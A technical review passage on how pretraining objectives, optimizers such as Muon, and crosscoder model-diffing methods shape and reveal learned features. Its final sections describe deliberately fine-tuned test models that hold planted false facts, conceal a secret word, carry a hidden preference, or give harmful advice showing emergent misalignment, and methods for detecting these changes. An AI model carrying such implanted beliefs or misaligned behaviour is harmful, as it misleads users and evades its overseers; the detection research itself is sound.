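Masked diffusion uses nearly the same loss as masked language modeling, but it hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. The model can therefore generate text by starting with every position hidden and filling in a few at a time.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of these objectives in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained causally, LLaDA was trained with diffusion from the start, and Dream began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained with diffusion. In LLaDA's first 13 or so layers, the representation changed very little, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between consecutive layers, and neighbouring tokens had similar representations. Qwen2.5 showed neither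 pattern, and Dream resembled Qwen2.5.

The researchers then skipped the six layers in each model that changed the representation least. On school mathematics problems, LLaDA's accuracy fell only from 79% to 74%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 62% to 4%. The version of Dream without instruction training fell from 74% to 16%.

Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundant layers to its objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 were also trained on different data, and LLaDA was the only model in the comparison trained from scratch with diffusion. The evidence is clearer that Dream kept much of the structure from its earlier causal training.

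Other studies have changed the objective partway through training, with mixed results. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment by Weller and colleagues, who trained matched causal and masked models with up to a billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. They then trained each kind on the other's objective for 50 billion more tokens, but this did not close the performance gap between them. The second stage was only about 3% as long as the first, so a longer one might have done more.

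Training with two objectives in sequence can also help. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that causal training followed by masked training produced better text encoders than masked training alone, using the same amount of compute. An encoder turns a text into a representation for tasks such as classification, for which masked training had been the usual choice. Models with some causal training were also less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. What a model learns therefore depends on its earlier objectives as well as its final one.

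### Equal loss, different features

The pretraining objective does not always determine which features a network learns. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from an artificial grammar so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss for predicting a hidden word, 3.196. They compared transformers that came close to this limit by training a linear classifier on each one's representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

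| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added a term designed to worsen performance on later tasks without raising the pretraining loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose representation is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the lowest possible loss but makes the grammar hardest to recover. Predicting words well therefore doesn't guarantee a representation that is useful for other tasks.

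Nobody would choose either of these alternatives in practice, but Liu and colleagues found smaller differences under ordinary training. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. In both cases, the better models lay in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. They also prove that the noise in SGD pushes a model towards flatter regions once the model has reached the minimum loss.

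A toy language of matching brackets shows why flatness might matter. A network can identify a hidden bracket by counting the opening and closing ones, or by combining many random features of the sentence. Both methods can reach zero loss, but counting also works on strings where the brackets don't match. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to such strings. Their proof covers only this language and a one-layer network, and their experiments used simplified text.

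In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an optimizer for training on varied sources of text, which favours weights close to the best ones for each source. They tested it on models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. They report nearly the same pretraining loss as with standard optimizers, but accuracy gains of up to 15% on complex reasoning tasks for the largest model.

### Failures that follow from the objective

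Models trained on the same data with different objectives can differ in their sensitivity to noise. Park and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet pictures, one band of spatial frequencies at a time. High-frequency noise lowered the masked network's accuracy much more than the contrastive network's. Fine-tuning both networks on labelled pictures narrowed the gap but did not close it. Masked pretraining may therefore leave a classifier more vulnerable to grainy photographs, although differences in augmentation could contribute to the gap.

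The matching prediction is that contrastive networks should do badly on tasks that need local detail, but the evidence is mixed. Masked networks were better at locating objects, as Park and colleagues expected. But when they tested the networks on labelling every pixel, the contrastive network scored higher, at 39.7 against 35.4 for the masked one. Similar patch representations are therefore not a reliable sign that a network will fail at such tasks.

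*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) trained a causal and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. The causal model began 99.8% of its stories with "Once", and only 3.3% of its five-word openings were unique, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model made occasional grammatical errors. Its stories also tended to start in the middle of the action, so some of the variety may come from failing to write a beginning. The comparison used one seed, and the diffusion model had 32% more parameters. The two models also used different sampling settings, and the diffusion model's repetition penalty could account for some of the difference in wording.

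The clearest case is the reversal curse. A causal model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to name the film's director. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small causal and masked transformers from scratch on 40,000 possible statements about 1,000 invented entities, leaving out the reverse of 200 facts. The training data included all the other facts in both directions, so the models could have learned that the relations were reversible. On the 200 missing statements, the causal model scored near 0% and the masked model 100%.

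When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model without ever hiding the first entity in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0%. They also trained a causal model, which reads only from left to right. They put a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, and trained the model to predict the full version. It scored 99.5% on reversed facts. The failure therefore depends on which words the model has to predict from which others, and reading from left to right doesn't make it inevitable.

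Hiding the right word is still not a complete explanation. From "*A* is *B*", masked training can teach a model to predict *A* when *B* stands to its right, but the reversed question puts *B* on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the transfer in a one-layer model. The support that *B* at position *j* gives to the answer *A* at position *i* is

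α<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub>,

where α is the attention weight and *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub> is a stored association from *B* to *A*. Only α depends on the positions. Training on the forward sentence strengthens *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub>, and the reversed question can use the same association if the model attends to *B* there too.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masked models seem to store a fact and its reverse separately. This is consistent with the one-layer model, where answering the forward question uses the association from *A* to *B* and answering the reversed one uses a separate association from *B* to *A*. Masked training can strengthen both associations from one sentence, while causal training strengthens only the first. A model can therefore answer in both directions without having a single representation of the fact.

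## What the optimizer does to learned features

SGD, Adam and Muon compute different updates from the same gradient, so they can lead a network to different solutions even with the same data and objective.

### Three update rules

Let *W*<sub>*t*</sub> be a weight matrix at step *t*, *G*<sub>*t*</sub> the gradient of the loss for that matrix, and η the learning rate. SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient, often averaged over recent steps:

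*W*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*</sub> − η*G*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Adam keeps running averages of each entry of the gradient and of its square:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)*G*<sub>*t*</sub> and *R*<sub>*t*</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)*G*<sub>*t*</sub>².

After correcting both for having started at zero, it divides one by the square root of the other, entry by entry:

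*W*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*</sub> − η*M̂*<sub>*t*</sub> / (√*R̂*<sub>*t*</sub> + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, and a component's strength is called its singular value. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, splits the average into its components, *M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>, and sets every nonzero singular value in Σ to 1:

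*W*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*</sub> − η*UV*<sup>T</sup>.

In practice, a few matrix multiplications approximate this result. An invented gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows how the rules differ on the first step:

| Optimizer | Matrix subtracted, before the learning rate | Its singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

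SGD moves twice as far along the stronger component, Adam happens to drop the weaker one, and Muon moves equally far along both.

### Strongest first or all at once

A two-layer linear network, which computes *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* from an input *x*, is simple enough to solve exactly. Each component of the correlation between inputs and correct outputs acts as a feature, and its singular value *s* is the feature's strength in the data. Dragutinović and colleagues describe how σ(*t*), the strength the network has learned by time *t*, grows under gradient descent and under a simplified Muon, which uses exact singular values and no averaging over steps.

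Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dσ/d*t* = 2σ(*s* − σ).

At first σ grows exponentially at the rate 2*s*, so the time needed to learn a component is proportional to 1/*s*. Under simplified Muon, the component's strength in each layer grows at a constant rate of 1, whatever the value of *s*. The product of the two layers is therefore

σ(*t*) = min(*t*², *s*),

and the component is complete after a time √*s*.

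Take two components with *s* = 4 and *s* = 1, and let gradient descent start with σ = 0.001 for both. The strong component is 99% learned at *t* = 1.61, when the weak one has reached only about 2% of its final strength. The weak one needs until *t* = 5.75 to reach 99%. Under simplified Muon, both components have strength 1 at *t* = 1. The weak one is then complete and the strong one is a quarter of the way there, finishing at *t* = 2. (The two optimizers' times aren't in comparable units, so only the order of learning matters.)

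For a while, gradient descent therefore produces a network that uses only the strong component and computes a simpler function than the final network does. This tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones is called simplicity bias, and simplified Muon lacks it. Gradient descent also slows down between one component and the next because it passes close to a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall. Simplified Muon avoids these delays, which helps explain Muon's speed.

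Effective rank measures how many components a matrix really uses. If σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ<sub>*i*</sub>² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub>σ<sub>*j*</sub>², then

effective rank = exp(−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The effective rank is 2 for two equal components and near 1 when one component dominates. In the example, it is almost exactly 1 when gradient descent has learned only the strong component, but 2 under simplified Muon at *t* = 1. Both runs end at 1.25 because the optimizers reach the same solution. The theory assumes tiny initial weights already aligned with the components, uncorrelated inputs, and updates computed from the whole dataset. It explains a difference in the order of learning, but the final features can differ only if the task has several good solutions.

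### When simplicity bias helps

The digit-and-pixel task has several good solutions. During training, Dragutinović and colleagues tracked accuracy on images without the pixel. Under SGD, this accuracy matched accuracy on ordinary test images until it peaked. Under Muon, the two diverged before the peak, so by then the network already relied partly on the pixel.

On images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the training pixel was faint, and Muon reached a higher peak if it was bright. The linear theory suggests an explanation. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns more of the digit alongside a bright pixel. A similar reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. But finding the peak requires images without the spurious feature,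 and a developer who doesn't know about the feature wouldn't have them.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that many methods for removing spurious features assume that networks learn these features faster or represent them more simply. Those assumptions may be less likely to hold with an optimizer that learns strong and weak features at similar speeds.

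In a second experiment, the routing task, the network had to learn a single solution to many equivalent problems. Each of seven input sources represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the correct output for a number was the same at all seven output destinations. Each source had its own linear encoder and each destination its own linear decoder, but all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible source-destination pairings.

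SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairings it had never seen, but the simplified Muon network did poorly on them, which indicates that it had memorized the 14 training pairings separately. Under SGD, a solution shared by many pairings grows faster than separate solutions because it receives a larger gradient. Muon discards the size of the gradient, so shared solutions lose this advantage. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, while the simplified Muon network's had a much higher effective rank.

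In a third task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon or Adam it could not. SGD lost this advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, or trained with cross-entropy loss. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

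### Evidence that Muon learns better features

Much larger experiments favour Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S). They also trained two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and used three seeds for every model except the larger GPT-2. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it doesn't train such models effectively.

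The robustness tests used images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and text with typing errors. To test transfer in vision, the network was frozen and a linear classifier was trained on new datasets, including one of car models. The language models were all trained further on instructions with Adam, so only the pretraining optimizer differed. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

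| Model and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.49% | 31.85% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.12% | 49.22% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on car models | 49.24% | 52.48% | 52.96% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models | 44.75% | 40.37% | 46.43% |
| GPT-2, perplexity after Alpaca instruction training | 16.25 | – | 15.12 |
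| ViT-S, margin at the final layer | 3.13 | 2.74 | 3.29 |
| ViT-S, effective rank averaged over layers | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, effective rank averaged over layers | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |

A larger margin means that it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer. Muon came first on every measure in the table, though sometimes only narrowly. On ResNet-18 it beat SGD by only 0.3 points on corrupted images, and SGD was slightly better on blurred ones. For the larger GPT-2, perplexity on misspelled text fell from 33.64 with Adam to 31.92 with Muon, while effective rank rose only from 28.34 to 29.67.

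Ruan and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a one-layer classifier. Each class has one feature of strength *a* that it shares with related classes, such as being a dog, and one of strength *b* that is its own, such as being a beagle. There are *n* classes in each group, and *b* is at least as large as *a*. The ratio between how strongly the trained classifier separates the groups and how strongly it separates classes within a group is

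√(1 + *na*²/*b*²) for Muon and 1 + *na*/*b* for Adam.

With *a* = *b* and *n* = 8, the ratios are 3 and 9, so Adam's solution relies far more on the difference between dogs and other things than on the difference between breeds. When there are many groups and classes, the more balanced solution has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank at the same training loss. Muon has the same advantage over gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small.

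The theorem compares optimizers at equal loss, but the experiments gave them equal training budgets. Muon trains faster, so its networks may be more robust because they are better in general. Results on three-dimensional shapes suggest that this matters. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, studied networks with built-in symmetries, such as an output that turns with the object when the object is rotated. They trained three architectures to classify objects from points on their surfaces, with four seeds each:

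| Architecture | Clean, Adam | Clean, Muon | Corrupted, Adam | Corrupted, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.91% | 82.08% | 65.76% | 70.12% |
| PointNet | 84.53% | 87.21% | 72.85% | 75.87% |
| DGCNN | 87.10% | 89.06% | 75.26% | 77.84% |

Muon was better throughout, but corruption lowered the networks' scores by almost the same amount with either optimizer, between 11.2 and 12.0 points in all six cases. In this experiment, Muon's advantage on corrupted data mostly reflected the advantage it already had on clean data.

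The gains did not carry over to every kind of data. Muon had a lower average error than Adam in predicting 9 of 12 properties of small molecules, but the difference was often smaller than the spread between seeds. On ZINC, another molecular dataset, Muon's average error was higher than Adam's (0.181 against 0.169).

Stupariu and Manolache also measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The largest curvature was 5 to 22 times higher with Muon, even though Muon's networks were more accurate. Liu and colleagues had found that flatter solutions transferred better under ordinary training, but flatness is evidently a poor guide for comparing these two optimizers.

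### Do the findings conflict?

SGD beat Muon in some cases on the small tasks, but the language-model experiments compare Muon with Adam. Adam did no better than Muon at extending the counting pattern, and it could do worse than SGD in the digit-and-pixel test. Replacing Adam with Muon in a language model therefore does not give up the simplicity bias that helped SGD in those tasks.

The tests also measure different things. Blur or a typing error damages only some of the evidence in an input, so a network with many useful features can still use the others. In the routing task and the faint-pixel images, the extra things a Muon-trained network learned were memorized pairings or a spurious feature. Ruan and colleagues didn't test inputs where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer, so their results don't rule out the failure that Dragutinović and colleagues found.

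The best evidence that the data determine which optimizer does better comes from *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026), which holds everything else fixed. The paper trains a linear classifier on matrices, some of which have wrong labels. Each matrix contains a signal for its true class and a private component found in no other example. The classifier can fit a wrong label only by memorizing that example's private component.

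The experiment compared two arrangements of the private components. In the first, they all shared a direction, so any weighted sum of them was still a single component. In the second, they pointed in many different directions. With 100 examples and a 45% chance that each label was wrong, simplified Muon classified new examples almost perfectly in the first arrangement, while gradient descent was close to chance. In the second arrangement, gradient descent was much better.

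The reversal happens because Muon treats all components equally. If the private components share a direction, memorization adds only one component to the weights, and the signal keeps a comparable share. If they are spread out, Muon strengthens each equally, and after long training the weights consist almost entirely of memorized examples. Braun and colleagues prove that a single step of simplified Muon can fit all the training labels and still generalize well in both arrangements, so stopping early can avoid much of the harm.

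*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches partly restores the strongest-first order. Along any one component, simplified Muon uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradients along two components are 4 and 1. Without noise, both steps would be 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 often flips the sign, so the average steps fall to about 0.31 and 0.08, almost in proportion to the gradients. In ordinary SGD, noise leaves the average step unchanged, but the ModelDiff comparison found that it can still affect which features a network uses.

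Muon and SGD reached different solutions even with small batches, which had 64 examples in the digit-and-pixel experiment and 14 in the routing task. In a language model with 162 million parameters, Jacobs and Burkholz found that quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they raised the learning rate in proportion. The effect was larger in a Vision Transformer, where the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest.

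### Effective rank as a measure of feature quality

High effective rank does not reliably indicate good features. It accompanied better transfer in the comparison of Muon and Adam, but memorization in the routing task. In the Vision Transformer trained with different batch sizes, larger batches raised effective rank and tended to lower accuracy. One exception in Ruan and colleagues' results is their SGD-trained ViT-S, which had a higher average effective rank than the Adam-trained one but was about five points less accurate on corrupted images and four points less on car models.

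A matrix can use many components because it represents many useful properties of the input, or because it stores separate solutions to what is really one problem. The spread of the singular values is the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires a test such as the one on unseen pairings.

Effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable. Stupariu and Manolache use the singular values in the formula, while Ruan and colleagues use the squared values. For singular values of 4 and 1, the first version gives an effective rank of 1.65 and the second gives 1.25.

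### Choosing an optimizer for its solution

Pascanu and colleagues argue that optimizers should be designed with the solutions they reach in mind, and they use forgetting as an example. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained from the same initial weights with SGD or AdamW. Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They argue that this avoids wasteful changes and leaves more of the network free for later tasks.

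The Shampoo networks had the lowest effective rank of the three. This is surprising because Muon's effective rank was high, and Shampoo without its running averages makes the same update as simplified Muon. The experiments differ in network size, data and stopping rule, so they don't show which of these causes the difference in rank.

Another example is an optimizer that favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies the update of each weight θ by |θ|<sup>β</sup>, with β > 0. Weights near zero hardly move, and training relies on the few large ones, so engineers can delete many of the small ones afterwards. Training is slower, however, and needs more careful tuning.

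One objection is that engineers could get the same effects by changing the network's architecture. Pascanu and colleagues accept this, but point out that a pretrained model's architecture is already fixed, while the optimizer for fine-tuning can still be chosen. Another objection is that preferences built in by hand may be worse than what a network would learn from data alone. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every optimizer already favours some solutions, so researchers might as well find out which ones and choose deliberately.

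*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea to spurious features. After training a network, the method finds the strongest components of its weights. It then trains again while removing those directions from every update, which forces the network to learn other features. Repeating this produced more diverse features in a case of extreme simplicity bias. The method doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious, but for the same reason it doesn't show which of the resulting networks to trust. Choosing one requires examples on which their features lead to different predictions.

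## Finding features that one language model has and another lacks

Researchers can more easily write examples that separate two networks if they already know which features differ. A similarity score such as CKA doesn't identify any features, and ModelDiff requires thousands of training runs. Researchers studying language models therefore often look for individual features in the activations of two trained models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version.

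### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of numbers *f*<sub>*j*</sub>, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

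*ĥ* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *b*.

Here *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction of feature *j*, *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is how active the feature is on this input, and *b* is a constant. Training minimizes

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub>‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, a sparsity penalty, discourages using many features. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The resulting dictionary is an estimate, and its entries may not match the features that the studied model uses.

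### One dictionary for two models

Training one autoencoder per model and comparing the two dictionaries would be misleading, because most of the differences could come from the autoencoders and not from the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

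A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations into a single list of feature activations:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>base</sub>*h*<sub>base</sub> + *W*<sub>tuned</sub>*h*<sub>tuned</sub> + *c*),

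where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

*ĥ*<sub>base</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup> + *b*<sub>base</sub> and *ĥ*<sub>tuned</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup> + *b*<sub>tuned</sub>.

The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

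‖*h*<sub>base</sub> − *ĥ*<sub>base</sub>‖² + ‖*h*<sub>tuned</sub> − *ĥ*<sub>tuned</sub>‖² + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup>‖).

A feature therefore has the same activation in both models but can have a different direction and strength in each. If its decoder vector for one model is close to zero, the crosscoder hardly uses the feature to describe that model. The normalized relative norm measures this as the tuned model's share of the feature's total decoder norm:

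*r*<sub>*j*</sub> = ‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup>‖ / (‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>‖).

If the norm is 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model, *r* = 3/4 = 0.75. The value of *r* is 0.5 when the feature is equally strong in both models, 1 when only the tuned model's decoder uses it, and 0 when only the base model's decoder does.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Four to five thousand features were exclusive to each model, but most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because fine-tuning had put an existing concept to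 a new use.

### Features that only look exclusive

The three groups result partly from the loss. Its penalty adds the two norms, which encourages training to shrink a small norm to zero. If the norms are 3 and 0.1, setting the second to zero lowers the penalty from 3.1 to 3. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors concatenated, the same change would lower it by only about 0.002.

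*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes 3 units to the tuned model's activations and 1 to the base model's, and λ = 1. For a true contribution *c*, the crosscoder learns the norm *n* that minimizes (*c* − *n*)² + *n*, which is *c* − 0.5. The learned norms are then 2.5 and 0.5, so the relative norm is 0.83 instead of 0.75. If the base model's contribution were 0.5, its learned norm would be zero and the relative norm exactly 1, even though the base model has the feature at a sixth of the tuned model's strength.

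The second, latent decoupling, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. At an activation of 1, a shared feature with norm 2 in each model adds 4 to the penalty. Two separate features, one per model, each with norm 2, also add 4 in total. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may report two exclusive features instead of a shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

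To detect both problems, they take a supposedly tuned-only feature and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β<sub>base</sub> = the β that minimizes Σ<sub>*x*</sub> ‖β*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup> − *h*<sub>base</sub>(*x*)‖².

Researchers fit the feature to the base model's activations and to the tuned model's, then divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. To find out whether shrinkage or decoupling made a shared feature look specific, they fit it separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs of the base model and to what it misses. The feature appears in the reconstruction error after shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other features have taken its place there.

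Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed these tests. They then replaced the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. This puts no direct pressure on small norms, and splitting a shared feature in two now uses up two places instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled chat-only passed. (Their version of the relative norm divides the difference between the norms by the larger one, so norms of 3 and 1 give 0.83. The two scales agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1.)

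They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, of the top 3,176 features, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the relative norm didn't identify the features that mattered.

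Many of the features that BatchTopK found have a clear meaning. Some respond to false statements by the user, some to personal questions to the model, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. However, over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured.

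Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why exclusive features are often hard to interpret. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models, so a shared feature worth having brings twice the net benefit. A dictionary has far fewer places than a large model has features, so an exclusive feature gets a place only if it is active often, which it can achieve by mixing several concepts. In the models they compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. To address this, they designate some features as shared, force them to have the same direction in both models, and apply only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, and the remaining exclusive features become easier to interpret.

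Even a feature that passes all these tests may not be new. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from one that fine-tuning introduced.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The competition for places is worst when fine-tuning changes very little. A model trained only on documents about baking cakes may differ from its base model in one feature, which hardly affects the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the two models as well. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ, a set *N*, and add the loss

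‖(*h*<sub>tuned</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>) − Σ<sub>*j*∈*N*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>tuned</sup> − *d*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>)‖².

The shared features can't reduce this term. To increase the difference, the researchers also ran both models on responses that one or the other had generated to ordinary prompts.

They tested the method on ten deliberately altered models. Two had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. One played a guessing game in which it gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The other six had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They showed emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

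For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three features with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if the texts that activated a feature matched the fine-tuning and if steering with the feature had the expected effect. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared features and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. Steering with the cake feature also made the base model endorse the claim about 450°F, which it normally rejects. The cat feature was less specific, since it made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants too.

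A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations for the same text. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, to show which differences come from chance alone.

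### Traces in simple activation differences

Comparing average activations may be enough to find out what a narrowly fine-tuned model learned, without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues run the base and tuned models on the first five tokens of random web pages and subtract the base model's activations from the tuned model's. They average the difference at each token position over 10,000 pages. Although the pages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference still reveals what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference translates into words such as "Culinary". When they steer the tuned model with the difference, it writes text that resembles its fine-tuning data.

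In a test on 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the language model GPT-5 had to work out what each had been trained for. When it had the activation differences and could ask each model five questions, it identified the broad subject or behaviour in 91% of cases. With 50 questions but no activation differences, it did so in 39%. When graded on details, it earned at least four points out of five in 30% of cases with the differences and in 1% without them.

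But the traces may be so easy to read because the training data were unusually uniform. If every document concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the base model's, leaving all other directions unchanged. The tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the constant signal were a form of overfitting.

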